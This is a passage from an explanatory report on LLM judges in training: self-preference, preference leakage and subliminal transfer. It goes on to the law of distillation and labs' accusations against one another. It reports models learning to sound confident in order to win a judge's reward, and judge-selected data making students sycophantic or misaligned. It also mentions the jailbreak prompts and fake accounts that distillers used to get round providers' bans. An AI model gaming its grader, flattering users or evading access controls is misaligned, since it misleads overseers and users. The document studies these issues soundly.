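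DeepSeek's group-based method can magnify small preferences even more, because it rescales each group's scores by their spread. If four answers score 7.1, 7, 7 and 7, their weights are 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, the same as if they had scored 10, 7, 7 and 7. So when the answers are otherwise tied, a preference worth a tenth of a point has as much influence as a three-point difference in quality.

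The formula also implies that a very unlikely answer stays very unlikely unless the reward is enormous, so grading rarely gives a student answers it couldn't already produce. A student that never gets an obscure composer's birth year right won't learn it from pass-or-fail grades, though it could easily learn to sound confident about the year if the judge rewards confident answers.

### Judges and text like their own

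Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own answers too highly. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that it correlated with models' ability to recognise their own summaries of news articles. But much of the apparent bias arises because a judge that got a question wrong may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong or inferior answer with a similarly poor one from another model and having the judge vote again. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline.

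Some judges remained clearly biased. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average of 62% of the vote, 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. GPT-4 showed the opposite bias on news summaries, giving its own inferior summaries about 18 points less than other models' inferior summaries.

A judge can favour its own outputs even when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge whether programs would pass particular tests, and compared the verdicts with the real results. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but it was 20 times as likely to overlook a failed test in its own programs as in those of unrelated models. The ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8. When the task was to check whether simple instructions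 such as "no commas" had been followed, only two judges showed a statistically significant bias.

During reinforcement learning the judge grades the student's text, so it matters more whether the judge favours text that resembles its own. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) made 9,312 judgements on pairs of answers from all four families. No model judged its own text. Every judge tended to favour Qwen's answers, which were the strongest, and this made Qwen's judge seem the most biased at first. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Each family's answers got more support from the judge from that family than from the other judges, by between 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma.

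Familiarity with the text may explain much of the family effect. A typical token in a related model's answer was about twice as probable to the judge as one in an unrelated model's answer, and controlling for this difference reduced the effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't treat that as proof that familiarity causes the effect. If judges do reward text they find predictable, reinforcement learning will push the student towards what the judge would have written, which is a slow and partial form of copying.

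*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* extends the finding beyond families. Its measure of similarity is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice test, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models of the same accuracy would do so. Two independent models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree on 65.3% of them. If they actually agree on 80%, $\kappa$ is 0.42. The full version uses the models' probabilities instead of only their top choices.

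Nine models acting as judges marked 39 models' written answers to up to 8,707 hard questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models more similar to itself, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Some of this reflects accuracy, since good models resemble good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%. This evidence is correlational, because nobody has yet made a model less similar to a judge without also changing that model's abilities.

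### When the judge's relative wrote the training data

A student can resemble a judge because it trained on text from the judge or a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed in *Preference Leakage* that this inflates the student's scores. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the student on each set of answers. They then compared the students in pairs on two benchmarks of open-ended questions, with each pair's teachers as judges.

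The leakage score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as judge. For teachers $i$ and $j$ it is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - \bar{W}_i}{\bar{W}_i} + \frac{W_{jj} - \bar{W}_j}{\bar{W}_j}\right)$$

where $W_{ii}$ is the win rate of $i$'s student when $i$ judges, and $\bar{W}_i$ is that student's average win rate under the two judges. If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%, the score is 20%.

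With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Li and colleagues then varied the link between judge and student, using GPT and Gemini models as judges:

| What the student learned from | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge's own answers | 23.6% |
| Answers from a model that had trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
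| Answers from a close relative of the judge | 8.9% |
| Answers from a more distant relative | 2.8% |
| The judge's choices between pairs of answers | 5.2% |

The last row compares copying with grading most directly. Its student trained first on human-written examples, then on the judge's choices through direct preference optimisation, a method that makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely without a separate reward model. Those choices passed on about a fifth as much of this bias as the judge's text did. The row's figure is the average of 7.7% on one benchmark and 2.7% on the other, and it comes from one student and one pair of judges, so the true ratio could be quite different. The result suggests that grading reduces the transfer of preferences but doesn't stop it.

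The judges did about as well as guessing when asked to identify their own students' answers, so recognition doesn't explain why they favoured them. But a small text classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. In another test, a separate model rewrote the answers in a neutral style while keeping their meaning, and the GPT–Gemini score fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutralising the format lowered the score almost as much. The judges seem to reward habits of tone and layout that the students learned from their training data.

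A developer who uses one model both to write training data and to measure progress will overestimate that progress. The overestimate grew with the share of model-written data in the training mix, and Li and colleagues found no share low enough to be safe.

### Preferences the student never sees

In the subliminal learning experiments, students picked up a teacher's favourite animal from lists of numbers. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge could also pass on a preference when the student wrote the numbers itself. The student, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, wrote five lists for each prompt. The judge was a second copy of the same model, instructed to love cats, lions or pandas. The researchers measured how much that instruction raised the probability of each list. They marked the list with the largest rise as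 preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected.

They then trained one student on these labels and another on the same labels reversed. On questions about favourite animals, the first student gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the second did in 82% of cases for cats and 96% for lions, but only 52% for pandas. The effect did not appear under more realistic grading. When an ordinary judge chose between two lists by naming one of them, the figures were 0%, 12% and 34%, so any shift in preference was away from the judge's animal.

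In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used a standard reinforcement learning method to train students with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The students wrote invented words or numbers and received the judge's log-probability for each text as the reward. The judge was the student's own base model with an added preference for one animal. In a paired run, the judge preferred a different animal, and the researchers measured how far the two students moved apart. Of 48 combinations of student, judge, type of text and animals, 17 showed a reliable shift, all towards the judge's animal. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges.

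The signal came from accidental patterns. Judges that preferred an animal gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with its name, and each animal's name also shifted the judge's scores towards larger or smaller numbers. Judges told to hate the animal instead still showed most of the number pattern.

The shifts were tiny. A typical one changed the ratio between the two animals' probabilities by about 7%, and the animals that students named rarely changed. Judges that favored harsh or rude answers affected how one student described itself, but its implied choices moved by one percentage point at most. No combination showed a reliable effect when the judge came from another model family or was a larger model with 8 billion parameters. A lab that buys grades from a closed model would normally be in one of these situations, and it also couldn't get the log-probabilities these experiments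 used.

A different base model may give less protection when the graded text is ordinary prose. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used a teacher's scores to select examples from an existing preference dataset. The selected examples made different student models more sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree with the user) or more misaligned, depending on the trait selected for. Random examples from the same dataset had less effect. The result resembles the phantom transfer experiments, in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary answers.

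### Choosing and correcting judges

One remedy is to use judges from several model families, so that no single model's preferences decide the score. Suppose one of three judges gives numbered lists an extra 0.3 points and the others don't. Averaging reduces the bonus to 0.1, and with $\beta = 0.5$ an otherwise even choice shifts to 55% in favor of the list, instead of 65%. If all three judges favor lists, averaging doesn't remove the bias, just as majority voting doesn't correct shared mistakes. In an experiment by Pombal and colleagues, a committee of five models from different families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. The improvement came mainly from including good judges, and less from mixing families.

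The choice of panel still affects the results. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of outcomes changed when they replaced a panel balanced between model families with one of a different make-up. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns against picking judges only by how often they agree with people, because judges with similar agreement rates can have very different preferences. One of the four judges it compared lacked the others' bias about answer length.

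A model may also learn more from a judge that is less like it. In an experiment from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, smaller models labelled data for larger ones across 15 tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%, and it rose most where the two models' errors overlapped least.

Hiding who wrote an answer removes another source of bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that judges raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another's, whoever had produced it. Self-preference disappeared under blind judging. Developers should also show each pair of answers in both orders, because the judges in Awuni and colleagues' panel changed their verdict in 55.4% of cases when the order was reversed. Neither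 precaution prevents preference leakage, which occurred even though the judges could not identify their students.

Developers can instead correct the scores afterwards. Li and colleagues tested this on answers that people had already compared. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured models trained on its outputs than it wrongly favoured their opponents. The difference was 17.8 points before any correction. Adjusting the scores with held-out examples reduced it to 7.3, and having the judge reason before deciding reduced it to 15.6. Prompting, paraphrasing and an automatic form of calibration slightly increased it.

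### Checks by programs and people

A program that runs code and compares the output with the expected result doesn't favour any style, so it passes none on. However, the developer has to run the check, because Pombal and colleagues found that a model can misjudge its own work even on objective criteria. If a model wrote the tests, its errors can also affect the reward. Similarly, a proof checker can verify every step of a proof but not that the formal statement matches the intended problem.

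Automatic checks also cover the tasks that need them least. In Li and colleagues' experiments, preference leakage was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on writing and programming questions. An automatic check can't determine whether a letter of condolence is tactful. In programming, a test can confirm that code works but not that it is easy to read, so developers who care about readability still need a judge.

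People can also judge answers, but they often disagree. In a study by Awuni and colleagues, two trained researchers compared 400 pairs of answers and gave the same verdict on only 66.5% of them. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb that human preferences are noisy but have little bias, while a model's preferences are consistent but biased. More data averages out noise but not bias, which is a reason to pay for some human judgements even though a model's cost far less. Lambert cites later studies that got the best results by sending difficult cases to people and most others to models.

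Spot checks are too small to catch most of these effects. In a sample of 20 verdicts, chance typically moves one side's share of wins by about 11 points, more than the family effect of 3.4 to 8.4 points. Detecting a five-point tilt takes about 400 comparisons between equally good answers, and the auditor has to know which feature to count. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), human participants identified the target behaviour only 21% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. A language model serving as auditor did so 57% of the time, but it may have biases of its own.

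Kim and Choi propose testing the judge before training starts. The developer gives the judge a named preference and then its opposite, has it score the same sample of the student's answers each time, and checks whether the difference in scores would push the student toward the named preference. In their experiments, this test identified the cases where nothing transferred and predicted which way the student would first move in the other cases. But it only covers preferences the developer thought to name.

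## What terms of use forbid and whether the law enforces them

The leading AI companies forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones. These terms generally apply whether the customer trains on a model's answers or only uses it to write questions and grade work, so a developer can't assume that smart distillation is allowed. The remedies for a breach are less clear. A provider would probably have a valid contract claim, though in some cases it could recover very little money. Its copyright claim would be weak, and its trade-secret claim would rest on an untested argument.

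### The non-compete clauses

OpenAI has one agreement for consumers and another for businesses, including developers who use its programming interface. The consumer agreement, *Terms of Use* (2026), took effect on 1 January 2026. So did the current business agreement, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. The first row below summarises the non-compete clause in a version of the business agreement that the US General Services Administration approved for government customers in April 2026. The third row comes from Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*.

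| Agreement | What the customer may not do | Exceptions in the clause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, businesses | Use output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services | Private classifiers and similar models; customising OpenAI's own models |
| OpenAI, consumers | Use output to develop models that compete with OpenAI | None |
| Anthropic, businesses | Use the service to build a competing product or service, including by training a competing model, or support someone else's attempt | Anthropic's express approval |
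| Google, Gemini API | Use the service to develop models that compete with it | None |

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same rule for European consumers. Mistral and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, also bar customers from using outputs to build a competing model, according to Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, a newsletter article for developers.

None of the clauses in the table mentions labelling, filtering or grading, but all of them are broad enough to cover all three. OpenAI's applies to any use of output to "develop" a competing model, and output includes questions, rewritten paragraphs and grades as well as answers. Anthropic's applies to building any competing product with Claude, "including" training a competing model, and the contract specifies elsewhere that "including" is not limiting. For a lab building a general chatbot, the clauses therefore rule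 out five of the six jobs described earlier, and arguably the sixth, writing the pipeline's code.

This is close to the substitution test, since what matters is whether the new model competes with the provider.

### Who counts as a competitor

The agreements don't define competition or limit it to models that are for sale, so a research institute that gives its chatbot away could still breach them.

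The range of competing models also grows with the provider's own business. In the earlier example, a hospital trains a small model on a chatbot's summaries of medical notes. A few years ago that model would hardly have competed with anything OpenAI sold, but OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, now cover ChatGPT for Healthcare and products for finance and for building websites. If the hospital uses its model in place of a ChatGPT subscription, OpenAI could argue that the two compete. The hospital would reply that a tool it doesn't offer to anyone else isn't competing in any market.

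Anthropic gives customers more guidance in a help article, *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, which lists tools that customers may train on Claude's outputs, including ones for summarising text, judging sentiment, sorting content, searching by meaning and spotting anomalies. The hospital's model seems to be allowed. Anthropic forbids customers from using the outputs to train general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended text generation.

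The article's list of forbidden uses also includes "using Outputs as training targets for models". Anthropic presumably means text-generating models, because the same article allows sentiment classifiers, and a classifier that learns from Claude's labels uses them as training targets. The article opens with a general ban on using Claude to train or develop AI models without written permission, which is stricter than both the contract and the rest of the article. The contract doesn't name the article among the documents it incorporates, so a customer in a dispute would rely mainly on the contract's narrower rule about competing products.

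### OpenAI's exception for classifiers

OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) allowed customers to use output to develop models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as they didn't distribute or sell them. The version that the US government approved in April 2026 has the same wording. This exception matters only for models that compete with OpenAI, since the clause doesn't restrict any others. For instance, a company could use it to build a private search model to replace one it rented from OpenAI.

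If a lab building a rival chatbot has a GPT model grade every web page in its training data so it can discard the worst 70%, it is using OpenAI's output to develop a competing model. The exception for classifiers doesn't apply, because the lab is developing a chatbot.

But the lab could have GPT grade only 100,000 pages, train a private classifier on those grades and have the classifier sort the other pages. The exception seems to cover the classifier, and the classifier's scores are not OpenAI's output. OpenAI could argue that the two steps were part of a single plan to develop a chatbot with its output. The contract doesn't settle this, although the lab clearly has a stronger case than if it had used GPT to grade every page.

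The same question arises for a reward model. A private model that scores a chatbot's answers arguably classifies data, but its only purpose is to train the chatbot. If DeepSeek had trained a reward model on GPT's grades, it could have argued that OpenAI's terms allowed it. Anthropic's contract has no equivalent exception, so a lab that uses Claude to build a filter or a reward model for a rival chatbot is still using Claude to build a competing product.

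### Coding help for a rival lab

OpenAI's *Service terms* include a section on code generation, which warns only that generated code may be subject to other people's licences. The section has no separate rule about competitors and doesn't exempt code from the general ban on using output to develop competing models. Read literally, that ban would apply if an engineer at a rival lab had OpenAI's coding agent write a script to load training data for a competing model, because the script is output used to develop that model. A court might prefer a narrower reading, in which the ban covers output only if the new model learns from it.

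Anthropic's clause can't be read that narrowly, because it covers use of the service regardless of what happens to the output. An engineer who debugs a rival model's training code with Claude is using Claude to build a competing product, even if none of Claude's output ends up in the training data. The ban on supporting a third party's attempt also covers a consultant who uses Claude to do the same work for a client.

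Taken literally, the clause would stop a competitor's staff from asking Claude to explain a statistics paper if they needed it for their model. Anthropic probably does not want to enforce it that far. Anthropic can approve exceptions, but the wording is ambiguous, because the words "except as expressly approved by Anthropic" follow a mention of reselling the service and might apply only to that. A rival lab that wants to be safe needs written permission that explicitly covers model development.

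### Training with permission

The simplest lawful way to copy a model's outputs is to use an open-weight model with a permissive licence. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work, and stated that this included distillation. Alibaba chose the similar Apache 2.0 licence for the Qwen3 models that Microsoft AI used as filters. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 under a modified MIT licence that requires very large commercial products to display the model's name.

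Some open-weight models have stricter licences. Meta's original Llama 3 licence prohibited training other models on Llama's outputs, so a developer who did this in mid-2024 broke the licence, as Legal Layer points out. Later Llama licences allow it if the new model carries Llama branding.

Some services label models according to whether customers may train on their text. NVIDIA's tutorial *How to Build License-Compliant Synthetic Data Pipelines for AI Model Distillation* uses OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models and has a setting that restricts requests to models marked as distillable. The tutorial's program has Nemotron 3 Nano, an open-weight NVIDIA model, invent products and write a question and answer about each one. For half of the answers, the program withholds the product description and tells the model to make things up, so that the dataset contains bad answers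 to catch. The same model then grades each answer for accuracy and completeness. In one sample, it invented a sweater's materials and then graded the answer "partially accurate".

In this pipeline, Nemotron both writes answers for a student model to learn and judges them, so its use is copying and assistance at once. Both uses are lawful if the licence label is correct, because permission comes from the licence and doesn't depend on which task the model performs. But the label applies only to the text, and doesn't guarantee that the labelled model's developer respected other companies' terms when training it.

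OpenAI's business terms also allow customers to use output to fine-tune the models that OpenAI offers for customisation. A company can train a small OpenAI model on examples written by a large one. The small model costs less to run, but it stays on OpenAI's computers, so the company remains a customer.

### What a contract claim is worth

A provider that catches a customer distilling its model can close the account without going to court. Anthropic may suspend a customer it reasonably believes has broken the non-compete clause, and may end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. Compensation is harder to get, and depends a good deal on how each company drafted its limits on liability.

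Suppose a lab spends $2 million on a provider's model in a year and uses the answers to build a rival service, which costs the provider $50 million in profits. Under Anthropic's contract, neither side can recover lost profits, and other damages can't exceed the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, here $2 million. Companies write such limits mainly to protect themselves from their customers, but these also protect the customer, and they make no exception for breaches of the non-compete clause. They apply only as far as the law permits, so they might not cover a fraud claim over fake accounts.

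OpenAI's contract covers this situation better. In its May 2025 version, the exclusion of lost profits doesn't apply when a customer breaks the restrictions on use, and the 12-month cap doesn't apply to "willful misconduct". The government version has the same two exceptions. If the breach was deliberate, OpenAI could seek the whole $50 million. It would still have to prove that the copied outputs, not the rival's own engineering or lower prices, caused the loss.

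Most such disputes would go to arbitration, which is usually private and so produces few rulings that other companies can rely on. Both providers can ask a court for an order to stop the misuse. A court could easily order a lab to stop using the service, but it is much less certain that it would make the lab withdraw a model it had already trained.

A distiller might also argue that the clause is invalid. Courts have generally enforced terms like these. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, an appeals court upheld a licence that restricted the use of data even though copyright didn't protect it, and in *Bowers v. Baystate* another upheld a contractual ban on reverse engineering. Legal Layer relies on both cases. The losing side in *Bowers* argued that copyright law should override contracts that restrict what copyright leaves free, and some judges have been more receptive to that idea. In 2024 a federal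 court in California dismissed X's contract claims against Bright Data, which had scraped public posts, partly on this ground. California law governs OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts with most customers, so providers can't take enforcement for granted. They also have to show that the customer accepted the terms.

A provider can pursue one distiller even if it has ignored others, which weakens the defence that everyone does it. Elon Musk acknowledged in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that AI companies generally did this to each other. But Anthropic's contract provides that failing to enforce a right doesn't waive it, and OpenAI's consumer terms have a similar provision.

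### Buyers of conversation logs

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Many ChatGPT conversations are publicly available, and Gudibande and colleagues built most of their imitation data from them. A developer who buys or downloads such logs and has no OpenAI account hasn't promised the company anything.

Even a developer with an account may be free to train on other people's conversations, on a literal reading of OpenAI's business agreement. The agreement restricts the use of "Output", which it defines as the service's response to the customer's own input, and responses generated for other users don't count as the customer's output.

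The seller's position depends on the provider. Someone who sells ChatGPT logs owns them under OpenAI's terms and isn't personally developing a competing model. Someone who sells Claude logs to a company building a rival chatbot may breach Anthropic's terms, which forbid supporting a third party's attempt to build one. If the buyer commissioned the logs knowing that the terms forbid this, Anthropic could accuse it of inducing the breach, which is a separate wrong in many legal systems.

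Terms can also be harder to enforce against a lab that uses a middleman to open its accounts, because the middleman accepted the terms but the lab may not have. If the middleman was acting as the lab's agent, a court could treat the lab as a party to the contract. If it was an independent reseller, the provider might have a contract claim only against a company with few assets.

Developers who build on someone else's open-weight model face a related problem, because they rarely know what it was trained on. Legal Layer warns that they inherit the earlier developer's licence violations. This is convincing for a model built from Llama's weights, which remain under Meta's licence, but less so for a model from another family that was only trained on Llama's outputs. Anyone who downloads that kind of model accepts the releasing company's licence and has made no agreement with Meta.

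Trade-secret law could reach people who never agreed to any terms, because it applies to anyone who knew or had reason to know that information was improperly obtained. Legal Layer says this would be extremely hard to prove against a lab that trained on a public dataset, especially after others had cleaned and mixed the data. It advises companies to get a written guarantee from their model supplier that no one's terms of use were broken. The guarantee offers little protection if the supplier has no money or doesn't know where its data came from.

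### Copyright in the outputs

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary published by the research institute LawAI, rules out copyright claims against distillation. Copyright protects works by human authors, so text from an AI system is protected only where a person contributed enough to it. The software that runs a model may be copyrighted, but a distiller never sees or copies it. Patents don't help either, since training on a model's answers doesn't carry out any patented method that produced them.

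Providers have also given away whatever rights they might have had in the output. OpenAI assigns its rights to the customer, which would weaken any claim against the customer for copying the output. Anthropic makes the same assignment "subject to Customer's compliance" with the terms, so it could argue that a customer who broke the non-compete clause never received the rights. That would help little if Anthropic had no rights to begin with, a possibility the contract acknowledges by transferring its interest only "if any".

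Other people may still hold copyright in parts of a conversation. A user who wrote a long, original prompt is its author, so a company that buys conversation logs could face claims from users even if it faces none from OpenAI. If a model transcribes a book, the author's copyright still applies to the transcription.

For that material, the question in the United States would be whether the copying was fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Legal Layer describes the case law as split. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, decided in February 2025, a judge rejected the defence because Ross had trained a legal research tool on material from the service it meant to compete with. Later that year, two other courts accepted the defence for generative models in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. A distiller's purpose is often closer to Ross's than to Anthropic's or Meta's. Fair use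 is a defence to infringement, so it doesn't come up for text that has no copyright.

### Is a model's behaviour a trade secret?

A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Rivals may still discover it honestly, including by taking a product apart. The US Supreme Court described reverse engineering as fair in *Kewanee Oil* (1974), and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act excludes it from the "improper means" that the Act prohibits. To win, a provider would have to show that the distiller used improper means to acquire a trade secret.

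Sokhansanj doubts that distillers acquire any secret, because providers give ordinary answers to anyone with an account. False accounts and jailbreak prompts let a distiller collect more text than most customers do, but an honest customer could get the same kind of text. The claim would be stronger if a distiller obtained complete hidden reasoning or full token probabilities, but Sokhansanj sees no evidence of that. DeepSeek's alleged prompts to Claude don't clearly count as an example, because they had Claude write reasoning to fit a finished answer and didn't expose the reasoning trace that Anthropic hides.

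Legal Layer takes the opposite view. It argues that the secret is the model's learned behaviour and the weights that produce it, and that the outputs only leak that secret. It also argues that the right to reverse engineer belongs to someone who holds a product free of restrictions, such as the buyer of a machine, whereas a customer of a closed model has access only on stated conditions and would lose the protection by knowingly breaking them. If the distiller used false accounts or disguised its traffic, the acquisition would be improper whatever the contract said, because the Act's list of improper means includes espionage by electronic means. Legal Layer concedes that if access was honest and only the later use broke the terms, a court might treat the dispute only as a contract claim.

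The argument from broken terms has a further weakness. The Act lists breach of a duty to maintain secrecy among the improper means, but a promise not to compete isn't a promise to keep something secret. OpenAI and Anthropic both classify outputs as the customer's confidential information, so the provider must keep them private, while the customer can generally publish them. It is hard to see how customers breach a duty of secrecy by training a model on text they could have posted online.

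Both sides discuss *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a competitor used bots to collect tens of millions of life insurance quotes from a public website. Each quote was free, but the appeals court accepted that the database behind them could still be a secret because nobody could have gathered so much of it by hand. Legal Layer adds an older case, *duPont v. Christopher* (1970), in which the court found it improper to photograph an unfinished factory from the air, although flying over it was legal. On this reasoning, 16 million exchanges through disguised accounts might be improper even if each exchange was acceptable on its own.

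*Compulife* doesn't fit distillation well, as Legal Layer admits. Each quote in that case was a record from the secret database, so a scraper who collected enough quotes reproduced much of the secret. A model's answers are not pieces of its weights, and there is no finite set of them to collect. A student trained on them ends up with different weights and, as the earlier experiments show, often only some of the teacher's abilities. Inferring how a product behaves from its outputs is also close to the ordinary meaning of reverse engineering. *Compulife* also involved alleged copying of software code, which distillation does not involve. One company brought a trade-secret claim over jailbreaking, but according to Sokhansanj, observers thought it highly questionable, and the case settled before a court considered its merits.

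If a court accepted that a model's learned behaviour can be a trade secret, the difference between copying and assistance would matter more than it does in contract law, because a model's grades reveal far less about its behaviour than its full answers do. A data-loading script that the model writes reveals almost nothing about it.

European law would start from similar rules. According to Legal Layer, the EU's Trade Secrets Directive allows reverse engineering but lets a contract prohibit it. EU copyright law has an exception that lets anyone analyse works they can lawfully access, including for commercial training, unless the owner has reserved its rights in machine-readable form. A distiller who got in with false credentials couldn't rely on this exception, because the access wasn't lawful. The EU also has a separate right that protects databases, but it is unclear whether answers that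 a model writes on request form a database.

### False accounts and computer-access law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, prohibits access to a computer without authorisation or beyond what the user's authorisation allows. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use. The Supreme Court held that this wasn't a crime under the Act, because the Act limits which information a person may access, not their reasons for accessing it. By the same logic, a lab that signs up under its own name and trains a rival model on the answers breaks its contract but probably doesn't violate the Act.

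The case is different if the provider has closed the lab's accounts, as providers often do when they detect distillation. A lab that then returns through false names or proxies is evading a barrier. Sokhansanj considers such evasion the most promising basis for legal action against mass distillation, and cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had used others' credentials on a public state website to extract protected records.

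A distiller would point out that those defendants took records meant only for particular people, while a new Claude account gives access to the same model as any other account. The provider would reply that it had refused to serve this lab at all. Sokhansanj claims only that such evasion could fall under the Act. If it does, a banned lab that returned under false names would have the same legal problem whether it wanted to copy the model or just have its own model's answers graded.

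### Competition law and new legislation

Distillers could also challenge the non-compete clauses as restraints on trade. California is hostile to employee non-compete agreements, but in 2020 its supreme court held that courts should judge restraints between businesses by their overall effect on competition. A provider could defend its clause by arguing that rivals remain free to train on human text, their own models or open-weight models. The defence would be weaker if all the leading closed models had the same clause and there was no adequate open alternative.

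Labs could catch more distillers by telling each other about suspicious accounts and payment methods, but cooperation between competitors, particularly over whom to refuse as a customer, can break antitrust law. An exemption lets companies share information about cyber threats. When Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026, Congress had extended it only until 30 September and was considering a longer renewal. Sokhansanj recommends official guidance or a new law to make clear that labs may share information about distillation.

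The main bill on the subject, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would authorise sanctions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it in April 2026, amid White House accusations against Chinese labs. The government can impose sanctions without bringing a foreign lab before an American court, a step that is one of the main difficulties with every claim described above. Sokhansanj expects sanctions to work better as punishment or as a tool of foreign policy than as a way to stop distillation.

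The US government has strong powers against trade-secret theft, including criminal penalties under the Economic Espionage Act and sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. Some people want to use these against foreign distillers. Sokhansanj objects that this would mean defining distillation itself as theft, and that the definition would eventually spread to private lawsuits. An American start-up that fine-tuned a small model on a few thousand chatbot answers could then face a trade-secret suit, whereas today it risks a closed account or a modest contract claim.

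Lee also argues in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* that the legal stakes depend on how a developer got access to the teacher model and what limits applied to that access. Rules against using false accounts and evading bans would follow that principle. Under such rules, a developer that pays under its own name or downloads an open-weight model would only have to worry about the terms it accepted.

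## Accusations between rival labs and how they are proved

AI companies have mostly taken complaints about distillation to the press and the US government rather than to court. A compliance specialist in China told Caixin Global (2026), the English-language arm of a Chinese business publisher, that this is because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. Courts have therefore had little chance to test the evidence, and the accusing companies still hold most of it.

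### DeepSeek, then three labs, then Alibaba

The dispute began in January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, but gave no details. Wildeford recalls in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, also spoke about it that month. DeepSeek answered in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. The company told the journal's referees that it hadn't trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text from other models.

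OpenAI raised the subject again in February 2026 in a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China. Yusuf Mahmood, who testified to the committee in April, quotes the memo as describing "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" at DeepSeek and other Chinese companies. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. Wildeford describes the alleged aim as recreating the whole training process, which would involve more than copying answers.

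In the same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek, which is the best known of the three but accounted for less than 1% of the total. According to Lawfare, Google also reported an attack in February that involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

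Anthropic next accused Alibaba's Qwen lab, in a June letter to US senators, of using about 25,000 fake accounts to conduct 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Alibaba didn't respond to the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, before it published an article on the letter (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). The article quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that the whole industry uses distillation. His reply doesn't address whether Alibaba used the accounts.

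### Washington takes up the accusation

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, sent federal agencies a memo on distillation. In it he accused groups based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models through proxy accounts, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

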